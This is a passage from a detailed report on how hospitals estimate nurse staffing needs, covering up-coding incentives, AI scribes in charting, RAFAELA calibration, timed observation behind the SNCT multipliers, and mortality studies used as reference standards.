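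The researchers could not simply compare people in private plans with those outside them, because healthier people may choose private plans. Instead, they looked at whole areas as more residents joined such plans. If scores depended only on illness, people who switched would keep the same scores and the area's average would not change. Suppose 100 of an area's 1,000 residents switch and the area's average score rises from 1.00 to 1.01. If nothing else has changed, the scores of those 100 must have risen by an average of 0.10, which is 10% of the area's original average.

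The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated in March 2025 that more intensive coding would leave private plans' scores about 10% too high that year, even after a standard reduction meant to correct for the difference in coding. It estimated that the excess would be worth about $40 billion.

A staffing estimate that was 6% to 16% too high would give the 28.2-post ward between 1.7 and 4.5 extra posts. Moving four patients to a higher rating adds 10%, so ordinary up-coding on a ward would be proportionally as large as the effect in Medicare, though not necessarily as likely. Geruso and Layton also found more intensive coding where insurers were more closely integrated with the providers who record diagnoses. That tie is very close on a hospital ward, where the nurse who enters the rating may be the one who gets the help.

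### Nursing homes after October 2019

Medicare used to pay nursing homes for short stays after hospital largely by how many minutes of therapy they gave. The top therapy category began at 720 minutes a week. On 1 October 2019, Medicare switched to paying according to patients' diagnoses and condition. Nursing homes then no longer received extra money for giving more therapy, but they did for recording a fuller list of problems.

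*Association Between the Patient Driven Payment Model and Therapy Utilization* (Rahman and colleagues, 2022) compared patients with hip fractures admitted before and after the switch to that payment model, about 200,000 in all. Therapy in the first week fell by about 13%. There was no clear change in how many patients returned to hospital or how well they could look after themselves at discharge, which suggests that some of the earlier therapy had done little for them.

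By contrast, the severity that homes recorded for their patients, including for nursing, rose well above Medicare's forecast. Medicare had set the new rates to keep total spending level, so it later cut them by 4.6% over two years to undo the unplanned rise in payments. Because the pandemic began a few months after the switch, Medicare's analysts also repeated the calculation without patients who had Covid-19.

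A sudden rise like this shows that homes changed their record-keeping in response to the money, but it doesn't show that the new entries were false. Under the old system, a home had less reason to record that a patient was depressed or had trouble swallowing. Some homes probably exaggerated after the switch, and others probably wrote down problems they had previously ignored.

The therapy result suggests a risk for staffing tools that count care, because homes changed the care they gave as well as what they recorded. If a tool gives many more points for turning a patient with two nurses than with one, a ward could earn the extra points by sending two nurses where one would do. An audit comparing the chart with the care would find no error, because two nurses did turn the patient.

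### Help is a different kind of reward

Griffiths and colleagues note that the SNCT is not used for billing in England. A nurse who overstates patients' needs can therefore gain only staff. This incentive is weaker than an insurer's, because an insurer is paid for every extra diagnosis that counts, while a ward with a higher score may get nothing. *Understanding Socio-Material Relations in Nurse Staffing Systems* quotes a finance manager whose organisation had about 250 vacancies and could not always fill the gaps with temporary staff. Hospitals in the study also had to pay for new posts from their existing budgets.

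Any nurse the ward gains may come from colleagues on another ward. Suppose two wards each need 28.2 posts and the hospital has 54 to divide between them in proportion to their scores. If both rate honestly, each gets 27. If one rates four patients higher than it should, it gets 28.3 and the other gets 25.7. If the second ward does the same, each gets 27 again, but both sets of ratings are now wrong. A nurse who knows the other ward may hesitate to be the first to inflate ratings, but one who believes everyone else is already doing it has good reason to do the same.

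On the other hand, help arrives within hours and the nurse benefits directly. A nurse can want another colleague on a bad night without having an insurer's profit motive. A hospital therefore can't use the size of the Medicare effect to estimate how much its own nurses inflate their ratings. It can still use the same method, which is to compare records before and after a change in the reward, or between wards where the same rating has different consequences.

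Some hospital records help decide both staffing and payment, and must also satisfy inspectors. *Institutional excellence reloaded*, an ethnography of a health care organisation based on visits in 1996–97 and 2014–15, describes nurses frequently altering patient records afterwards to make unfinished tasks look finished. Charge nurses also reviewed the documentation after patients had left and added to it where necessary for the payment system.

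Recording undone tasks as done can make a staffing estimate more accurate. If a nurse falsely recorded the fourth toilet trip that the man missed, the record would be closer to his need. But the next nurse would think he had been, and managers would see no missed care, so the hospital would lose evidence it could use to identify short-staffed shifts.

### Exaggeration, or work that was there all along

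Suppose a ward's ratings rise by 10% after managers start using them to send extra staff. The nurses may be rating independent patients as dependent. Or they may have entered level 0 for half the ward when nobody used the ratings, and now rate patients properly. Either change could produce the same rise, but the first makes the estimate of nursing need less accurate and the second makes it more accurate.

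A third possibility is that nurses give false ratings to make up for real work that the tool leaves out. *Understanding Socio-Material Relations in Nurse Staffing Systems* notes that the English and Welsh tools omit indirect care, such as coordinating and organising, and miss much of the work of admitting and discharging patients. One senior nurse described three patients who passed through during the day, all having operations, but did not seem to count. If a nurse responds by raising a patient from level 0 to 1b, the patient's level is wrong but the ward's total may be more accurate.

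The tool's arithmetic may create such a gap. Griffiths reports that the SNCT calculation deducts 9.7% for "ready-for-action time", when observers saw staff available but not occupied. This time lets a ward respond to a cardiac arrest or a sudden fall. On a 31-post ward, 9.7% is about three posts, almost exactly what the ward gains when a nurse moves four patients to a higher level. The resulting staffing figure might be right even if all four patients were classified wrongly.

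The most direct evidence for telling exaggeration from fuller recording would come from an outside rater who sees the patients before and after the change, without knowing the ward's ratings or how staff will be allocated. If the ward's ratings were lower than the outside rater's before the change and matched them afterwards, recording improved. If they matched before and were higher afterwards, nurses began to exaggerate. A single audit after the change could detect exaggeration but couldn't show whether the earlier ratings had been too low.

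Entries that earn no points can also help show why charting has increased. A nurse who is charting more fully should record more of everything, so if only the entries that earn points increase, the reward is the likely cause. Those entries may still be true, since a busy nurse may honestly choose to record the things that bring help. To check them, a hospital could look for independent evidence, such as whether patients newly recorded as needing two people to move them also have a matching physiotherapy assessment.

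Patient outcomes provide another check on whether a ward is recording patients at too high a level. Suppose patients who belong at level 1b have 6 falls per 1,000 patient days and those at level 0 have 2. If a ward records eight true 1b patients and four level 0 patients all as 1b, the fall rate for 1b drops to 4.7. But twelve patients account for only about 360 days a month, so the ward would expect 1.7 falls instead of 2.2. A hospital would need data from many wards to detect that difference, and better care could also lower the rate.

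### Notes that software drafts

AI scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the doctor to check and sign, have brought the same ambiguity to doctors' records. In American health care, the note also supports the bill. If the scribe records a second illness that the doctor discussed but would not have typed, the bill may go up even though the consultation was the same. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky describe health systems where both billing and recorded diagnoses rose after scribes came into use (*Policy brief: ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race*, 2025). They warn that insurers may respond by paying less for the same billing codes.

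Such before-and-after figures can't distinguish fuller notes from inflated ones. A scribe might record work that doctors used to do without payment, or add a diagnosis that someone only mentioned in passing. Doctors who save time on notes may see more patients, which also raises billing. A useful study would have independent clinicians listen to the recordings and list the problems the doctor dealt with, then compare that list with notes written with and without the scribe.

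Similar tools now exist for nurses. Microsoft announced a nursing version of its Dragon Copilot assistant in October 2025. It listens at the bedside and drafts chart entries on observations and care, which the nurse reviews before they enter the record. Staffing software that scores charts would process these entries like any others.

Charting by speech could remove much of the error that poor charting causes in an estimate. In the ward model, if a speech tool kept the unrecorded share of care at 2% however busy the nurses were, the ward would have 5.7 hours per patient day after ten rounds instead of 4.8. But even a complete record of the care given would not show the care that patients missed.

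Speech contains some information about care that patients did not get. The man who needed the toilet a fourth time may have called out, and a nurse may have answered that someone would come soon. Software that recorded the request and found no later trip could mark a missed need, which ordinary charts rarely do. Software designed only to write up care might omit the exchange or record the nurse's promise as a completed trip. Both kinds of software would put patients who cannot ask at a disadvantage, because a nurse may turn an unconscious patient in silence, leaving nothing to record.

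The staffing estimate would then depend on both the system that writes the entries and the one that scores them. For example, the ward with 840 points gets seven nurses because the hospital allows one for every 120 points. If a speech tool picks up enough previously uncharted teaching and reassurance to add 6 points for each of the 20 patients, the total rises to 960 and the ward gets an eighth nurse, although the patients need the same care as before. The extra nurse may well be justified, but the hospital set its 120 points per nurse when people typed their charts, and it may already have allowed for the work they left out.

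A hospital that cannot afford the eighth nurse might raise the allowance to 137 points per nurse, bringing this ward back to seven. An identical ward whose nurses still type their notes would have 840 points and get only 6.1 nurses. Introducing the tool ward by ward could therefore take nurses away from the wards that don't have it yet. A later software update could change the estimates again if it raised the tool's threshold for recording an item or made it search for items that earn payment.

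Short staffing could also leave errors in the drafts. A nurse with time to read them would delete a wash that never happened and add one the software missed, but on a short-staffed shift the same nurse might approve the whole page at a glance. The chart would be complete and on time, so it would look more reliable than the late, patchy chart it replaced, even if it contained more errors.

Hospitals could measure much of this if they kept each draft alongside the version the nurse approved. They could run the staffing score on both, and check whether nurses make fewer corrections when they have more patients. They could also introduce the tool on randomly chosen wards and have observers time care on those wards and on others, which would show how much the score rises without an increase in work. They would need to do this while some wards are still without the tool.

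## Nurses' judgement and timed observation as reference standards

Most checks proposed so far compare a staffing estimate with an outside measure, such as an independent rater's scores or observers' timings. The comparison can reveal only errors that the outside measure doesn't share, so a reference standard should be independent in three ways.

The reference standard should be independent of the tool. If a manager shows a ward sister the SNCT figure and then asks how many nurses she needs, her answer may be close to the figure only because she has seen it. The standard should also be independent of current staffing, or it will have the same understaffing bias as the estimate. Finally, it should be independent of the rater's interest, because a nurse who wants help and a manager who has to pay for it both have reasons to misjudge the need.

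A standard that fails one of these tests can still reveal other errors. For example, nurses on a ward that has always been short-staffed might overlook the shortage but notice that a tool leaves out night-time admissions. The two most common standards are nurses' judgement and timed observation of care.

### How RAFAELA turns judgement into a staffing level

Almost every Finnish hospital had adopted RAFAELA by 2014. *Nurses' Experiences of Nonpatient Factors That Affect Nursing Workload* describes how it finds the right workload for a ward:

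1. Nurses score every patient each day with the Oulu instrument, and the ward adds up the points.
2. The hospital divides the total by the number of nurses who cared for the patients that day. A ward with 240 points and 10 nurses has 24 points per nurse.
3. For four to six weeks, every nurse also rates each shift from −3 to +3. Zero means the workload was right, and a positive rating means it was too heavy.
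4. A linear regression finds the straight line that best relates each day's average rating to its points per nurse. The ward's optimum is the number of points per nurse at which the line crosses zero.

The table shows five days on an invented ward.

| Total points | Nurses | Points per nurse | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 12 | 20 | −0.5 |
| 220 | 10 | 22 | −0.3 |
| 240 | 10 | 24 | +0.2 |
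| 234 | 9 | 26 | +0.5 |
| 252 | 9 | 28 | +1.1 |

The best-fitting line rises by 0.2 for each extra point per nurse and crosses zero at 23 points per nurse. With 23 as the optimum, a day with 240 points requires 10.4 nurses. With the 15% tolerance mentioned earlier, about 9 to 12 nurses would count as balanced.

Because each ward has its own optimum, consistent scoring errors cancel out. If the nurses scored every patient 10% too low, a 240-point day would become a 216-point day, but the optimum would also fall, from 23 to 20.7 points per nurse, so the estimate would still be 10.4 nurses. Routine up-coding would cancel in the same way at the next calibration. The SNCT doesn't correct for such errors, because it applies the same multipliers to every general ward.

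The result depends heavily on the ratings. If nurses have got used to hard shifts and rate each one 0.4 lower than they otherwise would, the line crosses zero at an optimum of 25, and a ward with 240 points gets only 9.6 nurses. If they rate each shift 0.4 too high in the hope of getting more staff, the optimum is 21 and the ward gets 11.4. The line fits equally well with either error or with none. Hospitals usually keep an optimum for about two years, so errors in a few weeks of ratings can add or remove roughly one nurse a day throughout that period.

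The ratings are not fully independent of the tool either. HIMSS's *Process Improvement* notes that RAFAELA relies on nurses' judgement both to assess patients and to set the standard. One bad shift could therefore affect both the assessments and the standard, as in the SNCT evaluation.

### Whether the calibration works on real wards

Flo and colleagues describe RAFAELA as one of the few patient classification systems that meet the criteria for validity and reliability testing, but its results on ordinary wards are mixed. In the Dutch trial mentioned earlier (Oostveen, Ubbink and colleagues, 2016, *Pre‐implementation studies of a workforce planning tool for nurse staffing*), nurses on 12 wards of two university hospitals made almost 67,000 assessments. Their agreement with each other ranged from 38% to 91%, and the calculated optimum seemed valid on only one ward. Most of the nurses found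 the system easy to use, but the researchers advised against introducing it.

The Dutch nurses were new to RAFAELA, and experience helps. Junttila, Haatainen and colleagues (2023), in *How the reliability and validity of the patient classification system can be ensured*, followed the system's upkeep in a Finnish hospital for nine years. In the check where nurses score the same patients in parallel, 6% of units passed at the 75% level after one to three years of use, 42% after four to six years and 83% after seven to nine. Nurses can evidently learn to score patients consistently, but only four of the 44 units that used RAFAELA continuously passed the measurement that sets the optimum, which is the part of the system that serves as a reference standard.

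Nurses' ratings depend on more than their patients. The review *Measuring perceived adequacy of staffing to incorporate nurses' judgement*, by van der Mark, Vermeulen and colleagues, cites models of RAFAELA ratings on 22 wards. On the median ward, patient factors explained 45% of the variation, and adding other factors raised this to 55%.

The estimated optimum can also be least certain on short-staffed wards, which most need one. Fagerström reports in *Benchmarking by the RAFAELA Patient Classification System* that in 2001 the workload on Finnish neurology wards was above the optimal range on 89% of days and below it on 1%. If the ratings come from a period like that, the regression has few days near the right workload and has to extend the line beyond most of the data.

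### What nurses' judgement takes in

The case for judgement is that nurses can take account of work that no tool covers. RAFAELA's rating form asks about 11 specific influences on workload besides patients, such as students and meetings, and leaves a space for others. *Nurses' Experiences of Nonpatient Factors That Affect Nursing Workload* analysed 1,351 comments that nurses at 11 Finnish hospitals wrote in that space. The most common subject was a lack of staff or substitutes. One nurse had to handle every patient's medication on a night shift because nobody else could give intravenous injections. A count of points per nurse would not show this, because it counts all nurses as interchangeable.

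Other comments have little to do with how many nurses patients need. Nurses mentioned a 28-degree office, faulty computers and a sick child at home, and one felt that Finland's victory in the ice hockey world championship had lightened the work. A manager could fix a hot office by repairing the ventilation, but if the heat raises the ratings during a calibration, RAFAELA treats it as a need for more nurses.

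Nurses may also find it hard to get such judgements accepted. Allen (2025) found that nurses' professional judgement was central to managing daily risks, but that they struggled to put it into words for workforce planning. Planners gave great weight to efficiency, safety and hard evidence, and the staffing systems produced no evidence on some aspects of care and staff wellbeing that nurses thought important. A tool can therefore appear to match nurses' judgement because they have left out whatever they cannot document.

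Researchers have also studied nurses' judgement outside RAFAELA. Van der Mark and colleagues found 63 studies of *perceived adequacy of staffing*, meaning nurses' view of whether there were enough staff. These studies used 21 instruments, many of them a single question, and linked the answers to 79 possible influences, most of which appeared in only one or two studies. Better ratings mostly went with better results for patients and nurses, but nearly all the studies took measurements at only one point in time.

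Nurses can also interpret "adequate" differently. When researchers asked nurses whether staffing was adequate, some asked whether that meant adequate for safe, good or comprehensive care. Two nurses who agree about everything that happened on a shift could therefore rate its staffing differently.

A newer Dutch scale is meant to measure how adequate nurses think staffing is. It has 13 items, such as whether nurses could complete their care activities, educate patients and take breaks. For *The Associations Between Nurses' Perceived Adequacy of Staffing and Quality of Nursing Care*, van der Mark, Hendriks and colleagues (2025) used it to collect 1,550 ratings from 797 shifts on 15 wards. The scale runs from about −3 for extremely tight staffing to +3 for extremely generous staffing. Each one-point rise was associated with an increase of 0.97 in the nurse's rating of care quality out of 10,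 and of 1.04 in job enjoyment.

The items were highly consistent with each other (0.93 out of 1), but the same nurse answered all the questions at the end of the same shift. One of the items most closely linked to both outcomes was the nurse's level of energy, so tired nurses may have given lower marks for everything. The specific items are still an improvement, because a nurse's idea of normal staffing has little influence on whether she had a break, although it may influence which care activities she thinks she should have completed.

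Falls provide a more independent comparison, because nurses' opinions don't determine whether a patient falls. AONL's *Nurse perceptions good predictor of patient fall risk in med-surg units* describes a study of more than 1,200 American nursing units. On medical and surgical units, nurses' ratings of staffing adequacy predicted falls better than registered nurse hours per patient day, but in critical care the hours were the better predictor. Lake, one of the researchers, argues in *Nurses' Gut Check Beats Hospital Staffing Data at Predicting Falls* that nurses see complexity that headcounts don't measure. The study is good evidence that nurses can tell better-staffed units from worse ones, but it doesn't show how many nurses would be enough.

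Van der Mark and colleagues call perceived adequacy the gold standard for judging staffing from shift to shift, citing the scoping review by Griffiths and colleagues. Griffiths and colleagues are more cautious, treating professional judgement as central but warning that it may be systematically biased.

### Getting used to short staffing

Griffiths and colleagues are most concerned about a bias called *anchoring*, in which people's idea of the right staffing stays close to the staffing they are used to. Their review refers to ample earlier evidence of it. The finding, mentioned earlier, that patients had better results above RAFAELA's optimum would also fit with anchoring.

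The history of the SNCT contains a possible example. Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2020), in *The Safer Nursing Care Tool as a guide to nurse staffing requirements*, trace its weights to a Southampton tool that gave a level 0 patient on a general medical ward 0.9 of a post, the median staffing in a national database. The next version used weights agreed by professionals instead, and their weight for level 0 was also 0.9. They may have had good reasons for choosing a figure that matched existing staffing.

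The South Tees review shows a similar pattern, with the senior nurses' figure 5% above existing staffing and the tool's 22% above. Anchoring would explain this, but so would a sensible reluctance to ask for posts that the trust couldn't afford or fill. The tool may also have overestimated need.

Other evidence shows that nurses do not simply accept what they are used to. If the Finnish nurses had called their usual workload optimal, the wards would have been above the optimal range about as often as below it. Fagerström found them above it on 48% of days and below it on 22%. Internal medicine wards were above it on 67% of days and below it on 6%. A rise in workloads after the calibration could explain some of the difference, but the difference is hard to explain if the nurses had fully adapted to their usual workload. The Korean nurses whom Hong and colleagues surveyed also rated their staffing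 as too low, even though timings on their own wards suggested it was sufficient.

In the short term, a heavy workload may even lead nurses to rate the work for a patient as more intense. *Impact of Nurse Workload* compares two ratings of this intensity, one calculated from the orders in the record and one given by the nurse. The gap between them was larger for nurses with a heavier past workload. If it grew because those nurses gave higher ratings, they had become more sensitive to work instead of getting used to it. Tiredness after a hard week could raise nurses' ratings even if ten hard years had lowered their expectations, which would lower the ratings.

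Agreement between nurses cannot show that their judgement is accurate, because reliability tests miss errors that everyone shares. The same limit applies to *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, which measures staffing by how strongly nurses agree that their workload is safe and reports a reliability of 0.74 for the hospital averages.

Temporary nurses could help measure anchoring, because they work on many wards. A hospital could ask them and the permanent staff to rate the same shifts. Temporary nurses might find any unfamiliar ward harder, so the hospital could check whether the gap between the two groups' ratings is wider on wards that have been short-staffed for years. If it is, the permanent staff have probably lowered their standards.

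Van der Mark and colleagues suggest using machine learning to predict from hospital data how adequate nurses consider their staffing, which would spare nurses from rating every shift. Like the models trained on patient ratings, such a model would reproduce any error its raters shared, including rating a shift as adequately staffed because they had come to accept the shortage.

### How observers time care

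Timed observation doesn't depend on nurses' judgement of how much care is enough. In *continuous observation*, someone follows a nurse for a whole shift and times each activity. In *work sampling*, observers go round at fixed intervals and note what each member of staff is doing. If the rounds are ten minutes apart, each sighting counts as ten minutes of work, so a patient whom a nurse is caring for on 21 of the day's 144 rounds is credited with 210 minutes of care. One patient's figure could easily be an hour out by chance, but the errors shrink when researchers average over many patients of the same type.

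To calculate staffing, researchers multiply the average minutes for each type of patient by the number of those patients, add time for work away from the bedside, and divide the total by the hours one nurse can work.

Observers from outside the ward have no stake in the result, which is a clear advantage over nurses' judgement, but not all studies use outsiders. In *Strategic Optimization of Nurse-Patient Ratios Across Units and Shifts*, the observers were trained bedside nurses, and the nurses they followed knew they were being watched. People who know this may work faster, take shorter breaks or be more thorough than usual.

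The more serious weakness is that observers can time only the care that nurses give. If patients need five hours of care each but nurses have time to give them only four, the estimated requirement will be four hours per patient, even if the timing is accurate. Timings can also overstate need, because nurses with time to spare may take longer over a task than the patient needs.

That study's figures, from an Indian hospital, show how timings can hide a shortage. On the women's surgical ward, nurses on a morning shift spent an average of 7 hours 7 minutes on care and related work, and only 8 minutes on personal activities such as eating. The study's formula assumes that a nurse can work seven productive hours per shift. If these nurses' time accounted for all the care on the ward, the formula would give a requirement only 2% above the number on duty. Nurses with so little time to themselves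 might well have left some care undone, but the calculation doesn't include care that wasn't given.

Those eight minutes are useful information because spare time suggests that there was enough nursing time to meet the day's demand. If observers regularly see nurses who are free to respond, the patients probably got the care that the nurses thought they needed. If observers never see this, the timings are better read as a minimum estimate of need. However, nurses may have spare time only because they have stopped doing some of the work.

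Even on a well-staffed ward, no task would have a single correct time. The Belgian timings mentioned earlier varied widely for both washing and settling patients. The scoping review by Griffiths and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of 7.6 to 21.2 minutes for partial help with washing in bed. At those times, ten washes a day would take between 76 and 212 minutes. Griffiths and colleagues think the interval is wide mostly because cases really vary, not just because the sample was small. A short time alone doesn't reveal whether the patient was easy to help or the nurse was in a hurry.

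### Where the SNCT multipliers come from

To address this problem, the SNCT uses timings only from wards that meet a quality standard. Its multipliers come from a database that began at the University of Leeds, for which observers check each ward against 135 standards, with a pass mark of 70%. The observers also record, every ten minutes over two 24-hour periods, what each member of the ward's staff is doing. These records give average care times for four categories of patient.

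The Leeds categories differ from the SNCT levels, so the developers had to convert between them. In October 2012, staff made 40,000 assessments that each rated a patient on both scales. For each SNCT level, the developers then calculated the share of patients in each Leeds category and used those shares to take a weighted average of the Leeds times. For example, if 80% of level 0 patients were in a category with a Leeds time of three hours and 20% were in one with a time of seven hours, the time for level 0 would be 3.8 hours.

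This method assumes that patients in the same Leeds category need the same care whatever their SNCT level. If level 1b patients in a category need more care than level 0 patients in it, the conversion makes the times for the two levels too similar, and wards with many dependent patients would get too few nurses. The two scales match only loosely, as an early comparison found a correlation of 0.77 between total scores, which leaves about 41% of the variation in one unexplained by the other.

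The quality threshold reduces understaffing bias but does not remove it. For example, three wards might have identical patients who each need 8 hours of care a day, but enough staff to provide 6, 7 and 8 hours respectively. If only the 6-hour ward fails the quality check, excluding it raises the average from 7 hours to 7.5, which is still half an hour too low. A 70% pass mark can let through wards like the 7-hour one. If all 135 standards count equally, a ward can fail 40 of them and still supply data.

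The threshold could remove the bias only if a ward had to give its patients all the care they needed to pass it. Someone would have to decide what care they needed, so the standard would again depend on judgement. Outside assessors are less likely than the ward's own nurses to be accustomed to its staffing, but they may share the profession's general idea of what is normal.

The calculation then deducts the 9.7% of unoccupied time. Griffiths and colleagues infer that the best-practice wards had more staff than the tool would recommend. If the deduction applies to the whole total, those wards had about 11% more. The spare time may have helped them pass the quality check, and it is also the best available sign that their nurses were keeping up with the work. If the observers' records still exist, the developers could recalculate the multipliers using only wards with plenty of spare time and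 see how much they rise.

Outsiders cannot do this, because the developers have not published the average times, their spread or the number of patients at each level. The size of the database is also unclear. The Shelford Group pack describes 1,000 best-practice wards but almost 2,800 patients, which would be fewer than three per ward. Griffiths and colleagues give a later total of about 2,800 wards, which they got from a conversation with the developer.

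The tool's earlier versions allow a rare comparison of nurses' judgement with timed observation. The table shows each version's weights applied to the 20-patient ward based on South Tees.

| Version | Source of the weights | Posts (WTE) |
|---|---|---|
| AUKUH, original | Professional agreement | 29.2 |
| AUKUH, revised | Timed care on quality-assured wards | 33.9 |
| SNCT, 2012 | Timed care, with new double ratings | 31.1 |

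Replacing professional judgement with timed observation added 4.7 posts, and the next update removed 2.8 of them. For this mix of patients, the professionals asked for fewer nurses than the good wards were using, as one would expect if their judgement was anchored to ordinary wards. The comparison is rough because the wards, the patients and the examples attached to each level all changed between versions.

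### Observed hours that became expected hours

Care times observed in American nursing homes were later used for a new purpose. The Staff Time and Resource Intensity Verification (STRIVE) study timed the care of residents in about 200 homes in 2006 and 2007. Medicare wanted to know how much more staff time some kinds of resident received than others, so it could pay homes accordingly. For that purpose, it matters little if every time is too low by the same proportion. If one group of residents needs twice as much care as another and both get 20% less than they need, the first group still gets twice as much.

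Medicare later used the STRIVE hours to calculate each home's expected staffing, which it uses to adjust its public ratings for differences between residents. Like the SNCT's method, this multiplies the average observed time for each type of resident by the number of such residents. But the SNCT's multipliers are meant as a recommendation, whereas STRIVE's averages describe the time that residents of each type received.

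A home whose residents would have received an average of 3.5 hours a day in the STRIVE homes has expected staffing of 3.5 hours. If it provides 3.5 hours, it matches what those homes gave similar residents, who may have needed more. If the expected hours were wrong by the same percentage for every type of resident, homes ranked by actual hours divided by expected hours would stay in the same order. But if someone treated the expected hours as enough, a home could meet its target and still be short of staff.

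Errors that differ between types of resident would distort the ranking as well. Suppose staff in the observed homes had kept up with wound care but had little time to sit with residents who have dementia. The expected hours for those residents would be too low, and a home specialising in dementia care would look better staffed than it was.

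## Patient outcomes and changes in staffing as reference standards

A hospital can count deaths without first judging how many nurses are enough. If a tool correctly estimates the staffing patients need, harm should become more common as staffing falls below the estimate and level off as staffing rises above it. Several studies have found more deaths when staffing was below the estimate, but evidence that harm levels off above it has been much harder to find.

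### Deaths when staffing is below the target

*Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality* (Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues, 2011) used records of 197,961 admissions to a large American hospital. A commercial patient classification system set a target for registered nurse hours on every eight-hour shift. The researchers flagged the 15.9% of shifts that were at least eight hours below target, the equivalent of one nurse missing for the whole shift.

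The hazard of death, which is the rate at which patients die at a given point in their stay, was 2% higher for each flagged shift during a patient's stay (hazard ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.03). When the researchers counted only flagged shifts among the previous six shifts, the increase was 5% per flagged shift.

Poor care throughout the hospital is an unlikely explanation, because its patients died at 61% of the expected rate and the analysis allowed for differences between units. The researchers could not identify patients who had asked not to be resuscitated, which may have affected both deaths and staffing decisions.

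The study shows that falling well below the target is dangerous, but as with the SNCT evaluation, the result could look much the same if the target were too low on every shift. The target does seem to have left out some work, because each shift with unusually many admissions, transfers and discharges raised the hazard by 4%, even after the researchers adjusted for staffing below target.

Understaffing bias could also make the effect look smaller than it is. Suppose a unit needs 60 registered nurse hours on a shift and has 50. The researchers should flag this ten-hour shortfall, but if late charting lowers the target to 56, the shortfall appears to be only six hours and the shift counts as adequately staffed.

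Griffiths, Ball and Bloor (2018), in *Nurse staffing levels, missed vital signs and mortality in hospitals*, found a larger effect on the 32 English wards where Redfern and colleagues had counted missed observations. The hazard of death was 9% higher (1.09, 1.06 to 1.11) for each of a patient's first five days on which registered nurse hours were below the ward's establishment. The hospital had used the SNCT to set these establishments. Part of the difference from the American result arises because that result was per eight-hour shift, and a day contains three.

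The researchers also tried other definitions of a short-staffed day.

| Definition of a short-staffed day | Change in hazard per day, registered nurses | Change in hazard per day, assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Below the establishment | +9% | +1% (not significant) |
| Below the ward's own average | +3% | +4% |
| Below 80% of the ward's average | −2% (not significant) | +4% |

The results for registered nurses are in the reverse of the expected order, since the most severe shortages should do the most harm. The researchers doubt the data for the worst days, because managers probably sent nurses from other wards and the roster did not record it. That could explain the last row, but not why using the establishment gives three times the effect of using the ward average, even though the average was only slightly lower on most wards. The 9% is therefore weak evidence that the SNCT's figure has any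 special importance.

### Looking for the point where harm levels off

In a second analysis of the same wards, *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues (2018) tested whether the benefit of extra staffing levelled off. For each of 138,133 patients, they added up the staffing hours per patient day received above or below the ward's average. Each extra registered nurse hour was associated with a 3% lower hazard of death, and squared and cubed terms gave no sign that the benefit shrank as staffing rose. The ward averages were close to the SNCT establishments, so patients continued to do better when staffing exceeded the tool's figure. The SNCT evaluation also found no such threshold in shift leaders' reports.

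The Finnish finding mentioned earlier, that patients do better when staffing is above RAFAELA's optimum, fits this pattern. According to the scoping review by Griffiths and colleagues, more patients died when the workload per nurse was heavier than the optimum, but RAFAELA's workload measure did not clearly predict outcomes better than a simple count of patients per nurse.

One interpretation is that both tools recommend too few nurses. Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues suggest that registered nurse staffing in their hospital may never have reached the level where the benefit of adding nurses starts to shrink. They cite an analysis of North American studies in which the benefit did shrink at higher staffing levels, and English hospitals generally have fewer nurses than American ones.

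But the curve could also lack a bend at a figure that is right on average, because need varies from day to day. Suppose a ward needs 6 hours per patient day on quiet days and 10 on busy ones, the two are equally common, and harm is proportional to the care patients miss. With 7 hours on the roster every day, patients miss an average of 1.5 hours. With 8 they miss 1 hour, with 9 half an hour and with 10 nothing. Harm falls in a straight line from 6 hours to 10, with no bend at the average need of 8.

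The right number of nurses to employ may therefore be higher than the average need. The scoping review describes two modelling studies that reached this conclusion. In one, the extra staff saved money, partly because spare nurses could go to short-staffed wards.

In the English data, assistants were the only staff group with a possible best level. Deaths rose when assistant hours were above or below the ward average, which might mean the hospital had about the right number. However, a curve did not fit the data clearly better than a straight line. Wards may also have brought in more assistants when patients were more dependent, although the researchers found no link between assistant numbers and their measures of patients' risk.

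### Hospitals that are always short

Comparing a ward's staffing with its own average does not work if the ward is always short of nurses. If the ward needs 8 nursing hours per patient day and has between 5 and 7, a day with 6.5 hours counts as well staffed. In *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, Juvé-Udina, Adamuz and colleagues (2025) therefore compared staffing with an estimate of each patient's need. They studied 183,085 patients in eight public hospitals in Catalonia in 2016 and 2017.

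Their classification system uses the main problem a nurse identifies in the first care plan to set the hours a patient requires. Patients required an average of 4.5 registered nurse hours a day, and 2.6 were available. For 79.2% of patients, the available hours covered less than 90% of the requirement. The other patients had a 59% lower risk of dying in hospital (risk ratio 0.41, 0.37 to 0.45).

Much of that difference probably comes from how ill the patients were. The least demanding group required 2.7 hours of nursing a day and had 2.5 available, and 0.2% of them died. A much sicker group required 7.9 hours and had 2.4, and 5.5% died. Because nearly everyone had about the same hours available, patients with good coverage were mostly those who needed little care. They would have died less often even if staffing made no difference. Juvé-Udina and colleagues adjusted for age, the reason for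 admission and several other factors, but not for patients' other illnesses.

Deaths were lowest where staffing was 75% to 125% of the requirement, so this study does find a curve that levels off. But patients at different points on the curve differed in how ill they were, so the flat part doesn't necessarily show where extra nurses stop helping. The researchers also chose their 90% threshold by finding where outcomes were best in the same data, which makes a favourable result more likely.

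The study is more useful as evidence about the tool. Nurses working with 2.6 hours per patient still recorded problems that implied a need for 4.5 hours. An estimate based on patients' problems can evidently stay well above a ward's usual staffing, which a count of the care given could not have done. The 4.5 hours may still be too low if hurried nurses recorded simpler problems.

### Why outcomes rarely show how many nurses are enough

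Deaths are too rare for a ward to learn much from its own figures. In the English hospital, 4.1% of patients died and the average stay was 6.8 days. A full 20-bed ward with the same averages would have about 1,070 patients and 44 deaths a year.

Griffiths and colleagues calculate that one more registered nurse hour per patient day would be associated with an 8% lower hazard of death for a patient who stays the median 2.7 days. On this ward, that would mean three or four fewer deaths a year, but chance alone typically moves the total by six or seven. A hospital would need about 50 such wards, each followed for a year at both staffing levels, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding the exact point where the benefit levels off would take far more data.

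Missed observations are much more common than deaths, so their link with staffing is easier to detect. But nurses skip some observations for good reasons. *Nurse staffing levels, missed vital signs and mortality in hospitals* concludes that hospitals cannot use the absolute rate of missed observations to guide staffing decisions.

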